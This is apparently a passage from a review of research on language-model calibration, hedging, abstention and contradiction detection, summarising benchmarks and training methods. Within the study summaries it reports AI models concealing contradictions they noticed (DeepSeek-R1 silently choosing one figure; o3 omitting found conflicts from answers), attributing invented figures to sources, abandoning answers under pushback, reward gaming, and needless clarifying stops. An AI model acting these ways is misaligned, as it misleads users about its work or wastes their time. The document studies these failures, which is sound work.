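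This score penalizes needless hedges as well as missing ones, so the small gain suggests that many of the new hedges were added to answers that didn't need them. One of the models, OLMo2 13B, correctly named Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* when asked plainly. When asked to express uncertainty, it added that it wasn't sure whether he was the sole director, although the question wasn't about co-directors. This warning has little to do with the chance that the answer is wrong.

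The two findings are compatible. Tao and colleagues tested larger models, which may follow the instruction better, and compared hedges with whether answers were right. Eikema and colleagues tested small models and compared hedges with what the model would say if asked again.

### Asking for a number or stating the stakes

The prompt can request a percentage instead of hedges, but the percentages cluster near the top of the scale, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol in the audit described earlier. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report a similar result from 2023, when Harsha and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their own explanations. The stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of the explanations' quality.

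Even so, stated numbers can rank answers better than hedges do. On NQ-Open, the easier of Tao and colleagues' question sets, GPT-5 mini's stated numbers had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.60 for its prompted hedges. But the numbers had a worse ECE, 0.32 against 0.21. Numbers are probably better for a developer who can correct them afterwards, but a user who takes them at face value may do better with hedges.

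Telling a model to think about what could be wrong also helps only a little. When Damani and colleagues had their conventionally trained model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the six other question sets. Accuracy fell by about one point, and on HotpotQA the replies became more than twice as long.

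A prompt can also state the marking scheme. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They asked the question alone in one condition and added the credit for abstaining in another, which is equivalent to announcing a penalty for errors. They also tried having the model answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The scores below use a penalty of 1 per error, so a model that always abstained would score zero.

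| Model | Bare question | Bare question with check | Rule stated | Rule stated with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every score. The check did about as well or better without the rule, which fits the earlier evidence that repeated answers contain information missing from the model's wording. But with bare questions, the check lowered accuracy because it discarded some right answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who compared only accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to about 14%.

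The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but they were still overconfident about which answers were worth giving. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model chose to give were right, even though the prompt had specified when an answer was worth the risk.

Small models may not make sensible use of an option to abstain. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three of them 999 yes-or-no questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Phi-4-mini used it 1% of the time and got 38% of the questions wrong. DeepSeek-7B used it 42% of the time, but still got 44% wrong and only 14% right, so it did worse than chance on the questions it answered. Qwen2.5-7B did best, abstaining on 10% of the questions and getting 19% wrong. The experiment had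 no condition without the option, so it doesn't show how many errors the option prevented.

Neergaard and colleagues also placed the question at the end of conversations of up to 21 turns. When the earlier turns pushed towards the wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate as the conversation grew longer and answered "I don't know" less often. Phi-4-mini instead abstained more often. An instruction that works in a single exchange may therefore need retesting at the length of a real conversation.

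### Rewarding honest numbers

If right-or-wrong rewards teach a model to state 100%, a different reward might teach it something else. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtract the squared error of that number, the same quantity that the Brier score averages. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

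$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when the model's stated confidence *q* equals its true chance *p* of being right, and positive otherwise, so honest reporting maximises the expected reward. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

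When an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a reward that also scores stated confidence averages 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. The ordinary reward averages 0.60 in all three cases, so it doesn't discourage overstating confidence.

The correctness term is essential because a model rewarded for calibration alone, as in some earlier methods, can score perfectly by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence. The choice of penalty also matters. A logarithmic penalty is also strictly proper, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If it replaced the squared term, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The squared term never exceeds 1, which is small enough that the model still scores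 higher by giving its best answer.

Damani and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for each answer, which gave the model plenty of practice with missing evidence. They then tested it on intact questions and on six question sets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

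| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the miscalibration almost disappeared, while accuracy fell by about one point. On other tasks, it was about half as large as with the ordinary reward, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of some 21 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the new reward. When told to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, the trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, far better than the 0.34 achieved with the analysis but without the new reward.

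Training on 15,000 mathematics problems had a similar effect. The ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Accuracy was almost unchanged on mathematics and 1.6 points lower on other subjects. In a variant, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 well-written uncertainty analyses. This reduced the ECE on other subjects further, to 0.18, but accuracy there dropped to 43.8%, from 52.5% with the ordinary reward. They suspect that the model lost some of its knowledge.

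### Teaching the hedges themselves

A user who asks about a film would probably rather read "it was likely Woody Allen" than a confidence field. Eikema and colleagues directly train a model to use such wording through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired replies. They build these examples from the model's own answers.

One training method starts by sampling ten of a model's answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. Each answer is given a phrase expressing how certain it is, based on the share of the other nine answers that do not contradict it. A share between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely", for example, and anything above 0.90 becomes "certain". The phrases come from a list based on psychological research into how people interpret them. A second language model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model then trains on the results, without anyone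 needing to know the correct answers. Preparing the examples took 15 hours on one high-end processor, and training took about two and a half.

Faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B. Adding a stock sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer worked less well than working the hedge into the answer itself. Faithfulness also rose on questions from other sources, with OLMo2 13B going from 0.53 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.53 to 0.77 on TriviaQA, though its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Both sets consist of short factual questions like those in the training data, so this is an easier test than Damani and colleagues' move from HotpotQA to mathematics.

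Matching a model's words to its internal confidence doesn't determine when it should give an answer at all. For example, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley had. This was faithful to the model's samples, few of which named Elsley, but it was nearly useless as an answer, and "I don't know" would have been more helpful.

Training can also score wording by its effect on a reader. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a proposal by Band and colleagues (2024) that counts a statement of confidence as well calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated forecasts. This suits longer replies, where one number can't cover every claim. For example, if someone reads a paragraph about a disease and then forecasts the answers to related questions, grading those forecasts with a proper scoring rule indirectly grades the paragraph. Damani and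 colleagues describe a related method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in which a "speaker" model's reward depends on how confident a "listener" infers it to be.

Rewarding a model based on what readers take away from its answers accounts for the effects of tone and detail, which a list of hedges would miss. But training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so a model usually has to stand in for the readers. The model being trained may then learn to express uncertainty in a way that works for the simulated reader but misleads people who interpret "likely" differently.

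### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, summarise the December 2025 version as a ranking in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. Under their threshold rule, any penalty above zero for wrong answers produces the same ranking, so a model that answers whenever it is 5% sure and one that answers only when it is 95% sure can both follow it.

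Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for calibrated uncertainty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which discourages both needless hedging and bluffing. The constitution also does not specify how sure Claude must be before it answers.

One confidence threshold is unlikely to suit every request. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Users could set the threshold themselves, but they rarely do, so the model usually has to infer the stakes from the request.

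### Doubtful words without knowledge behind them

A model might learn only to sound doubtful. It could learn to say "possibly" when asked about obscure films but not about capitals, without being able to tell which particular answers are wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) could still be low, but its stated confidence would discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers.

Damani and colleagues' results are encouraging here. On the six unfamiliar question sets, the model trained with the Brier term had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.54 before training and 0.50 after training with the ordinary reward. If the model had only learned to lower all its confidence scores, its AUROC would have stayed near 0.50.

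GPT-5 mini also seems to decline mostly questions it can't answer. When Kalai and colleagues told it that abstaining earned nothing and that it should make its best guess, the share of SimpleQA questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed much the same, it got only about 9% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

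But the knowledge is patchy. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question and added up the average confidence the model stated in each distinct answer. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. For the model trained with the Brier term, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions. On those questions it still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other, though less so than the conventionally trained model.

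Eikema and colleagues' method has a different limit, because it uses the consistency of the model's answers as its standard for certainty. If a model repeats a popular misconception in all ten samples, the method trains it to describe the misconception as "certain". Fine-tuning the model's wording can't correct this, because the wording already matches the consistency of its answers.

The same limit applies to methods that edit a model's hedges afterwards without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents one that outperforms prompting across several models and benchmarks, but acknowledges that its calibration can be no better than the confidence estimate it starts from. The most robust estimate it tested came from sampling several answers to each question, which takes considerably more computation for every reply.

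## Whether models notice contradictions and tell the user

Models usually recognize a contradiction when asked whether there is one, but they are much less likely to mention it during an ordinary task, such as writing an email from instructions that clash. Researchers test separately whether a model notices a contradiction and whether it mentions it by giving the model the same material twice, once with a direct question about the contradiction and once with a task that depends on it.

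### Opposed roles

Lee and colleagues tested silent arbitration by putting two opposed roles into one system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The eight pairs were a helpful and a cautious assistant, a quantitative analyst and a plain-language explainer, a buyer and a seller, a supportive and a critical listener, a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, a conservative and a progressive, a Kantian and a utilitarian, and an introvert and an extravert. The prompt gave both roles equal standing and included no rule for choosing between them.

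The study tested five small to mid-size models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each pair of roles, the models answered 20 ordinary requests, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses, and one direct question about whether the roles were compatible.

| Response | Direct question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| States that the roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
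| Mentions a tension only | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions no conflict | 4% | 50% |

The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of their responses to the direct question, but in only half of their task responses. They took one side in 45% of task responses, blended the roles in 30% and answered from each role in turn in 23%. In the remaining 2% they declined or asked which role to follow.

Even the blended answers often favored one role. One grading model rated 35% of them away from the midpoint of a five-point scale between the two roles, and a second rated 54% away from it. The blended buyer-and-seller answers leaned toward the buyer 62% of the time. A user who reads a balanced-sounding answer about a purchase may be getting mostly the buyer's view.

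The developer's phrasing also affected how the models settled the conflict. The models answered from each role in turn more often when the prompt named the two roles separately, and took one side more often when the prompt merged the descriptions without naming the roles. These changes in framing shifted the mix of strategies almost nine times as much as simple rewording did.

The 96% figure can't be read as a detection rate, because all eight pairs conflicted and the experiment can't show whether the models would also report a tension between compatible roles. Asking about compatibility also suggests that there may be a problem. The prompts told the models to answer in character, which discourages them from stepping outside the role to comment on it. The test was also limited to single exchanges in English, and a language model graded the answers. Different grading models agreed well on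 which way an answer leaned, but less well on whether it took a side, blended the roles or kept them apart. Larger models may behave differently.

### Conflicting requirements in one request

ConInstruct, the benchmark that includes the request for an email of both five and ten sentences, tests more concrete conflicts. He et al. wrote 100 short requests by hand. They had GPT-4o add requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, and then write new requirements that contradicted these. Human annotators corrected the results and revised doubtful cases, such as "be brief" paired with a limit of 150 to 200 words, which do not clearly contradict each other. Adding one contradictory requirement at a time to the end of a request produced 864 test cases.

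He and colleagues asked models whether a request contained a conflict, and most of the proprietary models did well. The researchers scored detection by F1, which combines the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, barely above the roughly 66% a model would get by always answering "yes", so it could hardly tell requests with conflicts from those without.

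He and colleagues then asked the models to carry out the requests and sorted the replies into four classes. A model could ignore the conflict, ask the user about it, resolve it and say so, or do something else, such as refuse for an unrelated reason. The table shows the results for requests with one conflict.

| Model | Ignored it | Asked | Resolved it and said so | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
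| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which disclosed conflicts most often of the models in the study, told the user about them in 45% of replies to requests with one or two conflicts, asking for clarification in 36% and openly resolving the conflict in 9%. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts but ignored most of them when it had a task to do. The Claude models acknowledged conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies when there were one or two conflicts and 64% when there were five or six.

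When models chose between contradictory requirements without telling the user, they tended to follow the one that came later in the request. That is a reasonable guess if the user changed her mind while writing, but a poor one if she pasted an old template below her new instructions.

To make the model check for contradictions first, He and colleagues put a short prompt before each request. It told the model to look for requirements that could not all be met, to stop and ask if it found any, and otherwise to carry out the request. They also tried the prompt on the 100 requests without conflicts.

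| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

With the prompt, the two OpenAI models almost never stayed silent about a contradiction, but all four models also stopped for conflicts that did not exist. None of them did this without the prompt.

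How much these false alarms matter depends on how common real conflicts are. If one request in ten contained a conflict, then out of 1,000 requests, GPT-4o would stop to ask about 96 of the 100 with a conflict and 360 of the 900 without, so about four in five of its questions would be needless. The conflict-free requests in ConInstruct were unusually dense, averaging 139 words and at least six kinds of requirement, so simpler requests would probably cause fewer false alarms. These models are also old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

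### Flawed problems and mismatched pictures

A contradiction may also lie in the facts the user supplies. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems. Half contained contradictory statements, and the other half included a worked solution with a mistake. They gave each problem to fifteen models, both with and without an instruction to check for errors.

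With the instruction, the share of errors that GPT-4o pointed out rose from 11.0% to 57.4%, and o4-mini's share rose from 4.0% to 74.2%. DeepSeek-V3 did best without the instruction, at 40.5%, and rose to 68.8% with it. Li and colleagues didn't try the instruction on sound problems, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Given He and colleagues' results, it could be substantial.

Some models noticed the contradiction but didn't mention it in their answer. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the text also says she uses 182. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 returned to the mismatch several times and acknowledged the contradiction. It then guessed that the problem's author wanted the 182 and gave a total of 364 yards, without telling the user that it had disregarded part of the question.

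Reasoning about such problems can also take a lot of compute. On the easier problems, o3-mini's responses to the flawed versions were 3.9 times as long as its responses to the originals, but it pointed out only 14.4% of errors across the full set.

Newer models do somewhat better without prompting. *RPCBench* (2026) tests 11 models, including Qwen3.5-Plus, on 400 matched pairs of requests for recommendations, one with a flawed premise and one without. The models detected the flaw in 49.45% of the flawed requests and reported one in only 0.55% of the sound ones. If one request in ten were flawed, 1,000 requests would produce about 49 correct warnings and five false ones. A user would therefore have good reason to take the warnings seriously, even though the models missed about half the flaws. RPCBench and ConInstruct use different models and tasks, so the gap between their false-alarm rates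 can't be attributed entirely to the checking prompt.

Whether a false premise lets the model produce an answer also seems to matter. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem that asks for a total in dollars but gives no prices. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total. When the question instead added an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 items and answered $42, without mentioning that the original problem gave no price. The question introduced the price with "given that", which a reader could fairly take as permission to assume it, but models sometimes also attributed an invented figure to the source passage.

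*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models check a request against the image that comes with it. It uses 654 pairs of images and requests, each with a hidden flaw. In 272 of the pairs, the image contains contradictory facts, such as a shopping page whose title names one brand of lipstick while its specifications name another.

OpenAI's o3 handled 25% of these contradictions correctly when given only the task, but identified 75% when asked whether the page contained one. GPT-4o scored 32% and 29%, so asking directly did not help it. GPT-4o may have failed partly because it did not notice the contradictions, whereas o3 more often failed to mention them.

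Yan and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning separately from their answers. Both models identified contradictions more often in the reasoning than in the answers, by 35 percentage points for o3 and 38 for GPT-4o. This is strong evidence that the models found contradictions they didn't mention in their answers, although a request for a short final answer may encourage such omissions.

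A prompt describing the model as cautious and willing to question the request raised both models' scores on contradictions by 12 points. When allowed to ask a question, GPT-4o did so in 52% of cases across all the flawed images, and o3 in 14%. When Yan and colleagues required the models to ask a question, about 95% of both models' questions concerned the hidden flaw. But every image and request had a flaw, so the experiment could not show how often the models would ask needless questions about sensible requests.

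### Documents that disagree

A system that answers from documents first has to find where they disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) checks a claim against each document separately and reports a conflict if one document supports the claim and another contradicts it. Using this method on 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2% of the examples without one.

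Many of those conflicts were artificial, such as a changed founding date, and real ones are harder to find. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model found 67.4% of a set of real contradictions from Wikipedia. It found 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required some reasoning. On a separate test, it wrongly reported a conflict in 30.7% of the pairs where one sentence neither supported nor refuted the other. The model's stated confidence did not help identify these errors, because it was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every conflict it reported on that test.

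Contradictions within a single document can be even harder to detect. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found 79% of them but also raised false alarms on 30% of consistent documents. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested models on sets of retrieved documents. Their accuracy on contradictions within a single document ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and prompt, and contradictions between two documents were consistently easier to detect.

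A system's design can keep a model from detecting contradictions it would otherwise catch. Many products now divide a long document among several AI agents and combine their findings into one report. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, tested this setup on contracts and specifications in which two distant sections contradicted each other. In one contract, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another sent termination disputes to a court in Tokyo.

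Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5% of the contradictions when one agent read the whole document, but 15.0% when five agents each read a part. Every model that could find such contradictions alone lost at least two thirds of its detection rate when the document was split. No agent saw both contradictory clauses, so giving each agent a better checking prompt would not solve the problem. A user who sees only the combined report can't tell that no agent compared the clauses.

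Even when a model has all the sources, it may write as if they agreed. Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 short reports from passages that disagreed. One prompt did not mention conflicts, a second told the models to hedge and to acknowledge conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting disagreements. The table shows the share of claims that some passages supported and others contradicted. A lower share is better, because a claim that includes both sides should not contradict either.

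| Model | No mention of conflicts | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions made very little difference, which is surprising given how much a checking prompt changed how models handled conflicting requirements. The scoring may partly explain this. A sentence like "A found a benefit, but B found none" discloses the disagreement, but the method may split it into two claims and count each as one-sided. The detailed rules encourage such sentences, so the table may understate how much they helped. All the passages in this test disagreed, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate.

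Showing a model the specific conflicts improves accuracy more than a general instruction does. Liu and colleagues had four models answer the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA using search results, then listed the conflicts between those results and each answer and asked the models to try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was instructed to weigh the evidence carefully. The other three models improved by 1 to 2.5 points. The experiment measured whether the final answers were correct, not whether the models told the user about the conflicts.

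A model can also disclose a conflict and then give advice that ignores it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations about health, finance and other risky subjects in which misleading documents accumulated over several turns. When the prompt allowed Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty, the share of its replies that acknowledged a contradiction rose from 51% to 87%, and the share of dangerous final recommendations fell from 67% to 35%. In Llama 3 8B, acknowledgements rose from 24% to 92%, but dangerous recommendations also rose, from 39% to 47%.

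These percentages are very rough. The model that graded danger agreed with people only slightly more than chance, and it overstated the danger about threefold. The count of acknowledgements relied on keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of that count. Human grading did support the main finding that acknowledging a contradiction often fails to make the advice safer, and it also showed an improvement in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who tests a flagging prompt should therefore check the advice as well as the warning.

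### Challenges to the model's own answer

A model's earlier answer may also contradict what a user or a new source says. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) studied how readily models abandon that answer and whether this depends on their internal uncertainty.

Qi and Lerman asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four claims were clearly false, such as one that 5G signals damage DNA. Four overstated a real effect, and four were defensible but too absolute, such as one that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit beyond 7,500. Each model then wrote a counterclaim to its own rating. The researchers presented the counterclaim with one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and one of four levels of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial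 of 8,200.

Their measure, trust elasticity, divides the model's movement toward the counterclaim by the strength of the challenge:

$$\mathrm{TE}=\frac{d\,(s_1-s_0)}{a\,e}$$

Here *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the ratings before and after the challenge, and *d* is 1 or −1, chosen so that movement toward the counterclaim is positive. The source's authority *a* and the quality of the evidence *e* each range from 1 to 4. A two-point move toward the counterclaim scores 2 if the Reddit user cites the pilot study, but 0.125 if the World Health Organization cites the large trial. The measure therefore mostly reflects how far a model moves in response to weak challenges.

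| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Too absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The models mostly kept their positions on clearly false claims and changed them more on the others. This is partly desirable, since a good reader would also soften an absolute claim after seeing evidence against it from a large trial.

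Qi and Lerman could measure internal uncertainty only in Qwen and Llama, using the spread of each model's probabilities over the seven ratings. In Qwen, movement was associated with the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty (r = 0.18). In Llama, it was associated with how much the spread changed after the challenge (r = 0.19). Neither association appeared clearly in the other model.

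Both correlations are weak, each accounting for less than 4% of the variation. Llama's result is also of little use for prediction, because the change in spread is known only after the challenge and may be part of the same shift. The study used 12 claims from one field, and the counterclaims differed between models, so it can't establish that uncertainty causes models to give way.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) finds a stronger relationship by comparing questions a model was certain about with questions it was uncertain about. When users pushed back, models switched their answers more often on the uncertain questions, by an average of 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the question set. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the difference was 70.2 points. GPT-5.4 also switched more often when the user's wrong suggestion was plausible.

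A model that changes its answer after pushback may therefore have been unsure all along, and the change doesn't mean that the user was right. Stating any such uncertainty in the first answer would have been more useful.

Qi and Lerman's prompt told the models that the new claim might conflict with their earlier rating, so their experiment did not test whether models notice such conflicts on their own. No published study appears to have tested a prompt that tells a model to flag contradictions with its own earlier answers, so the benefit and false-alarm rate of such a prompt are unknown. The closest evidence is from *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which had models check written chains of reasoning for planted errors. The models found between 70% and 94% of the contradictions, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. With the main prompt, they also reported errors in 20% of the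 sound chains.

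## When to stop, ask or continue

An assistant that finds a contradiction can tell the user about it in four ways. For example, an employee's company memo might give October 28 as the date of a conference, while the company website gives October 29. The assistant could ask her which source to follow. It could report the conflict and give both dates with their sources. It could use the website's date and tell her it assumed the website notice replaces the memo. Or it could abstain and explain that the documents don't settle the date. Silent arbitration, where the assistant picks a date without mentioning the conflict, gives her no chance to correct a bad choice.

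If she only wants to know the date, answering both ways is probably best, because it takes a few seconds to read and doesn't require another message. This works less well when she has given the assistant a task that needs a single date, such as drawing up a timetable or inviting guests. The assistant then has to ask or assume. Abstaining makes most sense when she doesn't know the answer either, because asking her would take up her time without settling anything.

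### When a question is worth its cost

A model should ask when the expected loss a question would prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption. Suppose the model's preferred reading has a probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong guess costs *L*, a question costs *c*, and the user can answer reliably. The model should then ask when

$$pL>c$$

Suppose a timetable built on the wrong date would take the employee 20 minutes to redo, and answering a question would take her 2 minutes. The assistant should ask if the chance that it has the wrong date is above 2/20, or 10%. If there is a 30% chance that the memo's date is right after all, guessing adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes of rework on average, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 5%, guessing adds 1 minute on average, so the assistant should continue and state its assumption.

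Stating the assumption can also reduce the time lost to a wrong guess. If the employee reads the note, spots the error at once and needs only 5 minutes to fix the timetable, a guess with a 30% chance of being wrong takes an average of 1.5 minutes of her time, slightly less than a question would.

The drawbacks of asking a question also depend on what other tasks are under way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, when one person has to divide their attention among several tasks. An agent that can work on something else while it waits loses less time by asking. But each question takes attention the person could have given to another task, which is a reason for the agent to look for the missing information itself first.

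Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out a more general rule for cases with many possible readings. The model assigns a probability *b*(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want, and a utility *U*(θ, *a*) to each action *a* it could take. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

For each question *q* it might ask, the model predicts the possible answers *y* and how each would change its probabilities, giving *b_y*. The value of the question is the average improvement in its best action:

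$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The model subtracts the burden of asking each question from the question's value, then asks the one with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero. In the timetable example at 30%, acting now is worth −6 minutes and acting after a reliable answer is worth 0, so the question is worth 6 minutes, or 4 after subtracting 2 for the burden of asking. A question has no value if the model would do the same thing whatever the answer.

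Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, predicting which flight someone would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. With varying penalties per question, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had tuned for each task. The rule needs no such tuning, but somebody still has to put a value on success and on the user's time. The researchers chose these values themselves. For example, they made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

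An overconfident model will also ask too rarely. In one set of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers from the audit described earlier, average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. In the timetable example, a model this overconfident would estimate that guessing would lose 0.3 minutes on average, and would carry on. The true average loss would be 3.4 minutes, so it should have asked.

### Actions that cannot be undone

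Suppose the employee instead wants the assistant to email invitations to 200 guests. If a wrong date makes each guest spend 10 minutes rearranging plans, they lose 2,000 minutes in total. A 5% chance of error then wastes 100 minutes on average, while asking a question takes 2. The break-even chance of error falls from 10% to 0.1%. Stating an assumption hardly helps, because the guests would have the email before the employee could object.

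Models' confidence estimates are far too inaccurate to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. A sensible policy is therefore for the assistant to ask the user before every high-stakes action that can't be undone, however sure the model seems. If the task is to send invitations, for example, the assistant can draft them and ask just before sending them, so that a wrong guess wastes only the draft.

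This policy would probably interrupt people less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the surrounding system, so the figure is approximate.

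### Refusing to answer from flawed documents

Abstention is easier to test than the other options, because researchers can construct documents that don't support any answer. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) began with 100 questions that leading models answered correctly from a single passage. They then had language models edit the question or the passage to add one of six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle.

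A contradictory passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Each flaw comes in three intensities:

| Intensity | What the edit does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Adds a subtle problem that a competent model can resolve | Answer |
| Medium | Creates a clear defect that leaves no reliable answer | Refuse |
| High | Creates a severe defect, often a logical paradox | Refuse |

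In the revenue example, a low-intensity contradiction might be an old figure that the passage corrects. Without these cases, a model that refuses whenever two numbers differ would get a perfect score.

Four models wrote the edits, and an edit entered the test only if all four approved it. A human expert then checked a sample and accepted 96.7% of the contradictions. The test has 1,600 cases based on single passages. A harder version has 1,506 cases with ten passages each, some of them irrelevant.

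The models had to either answer or refuse with a code giving the reason. On single passages, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With ten passages, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Much of the drop came from models answering when they should have refused.

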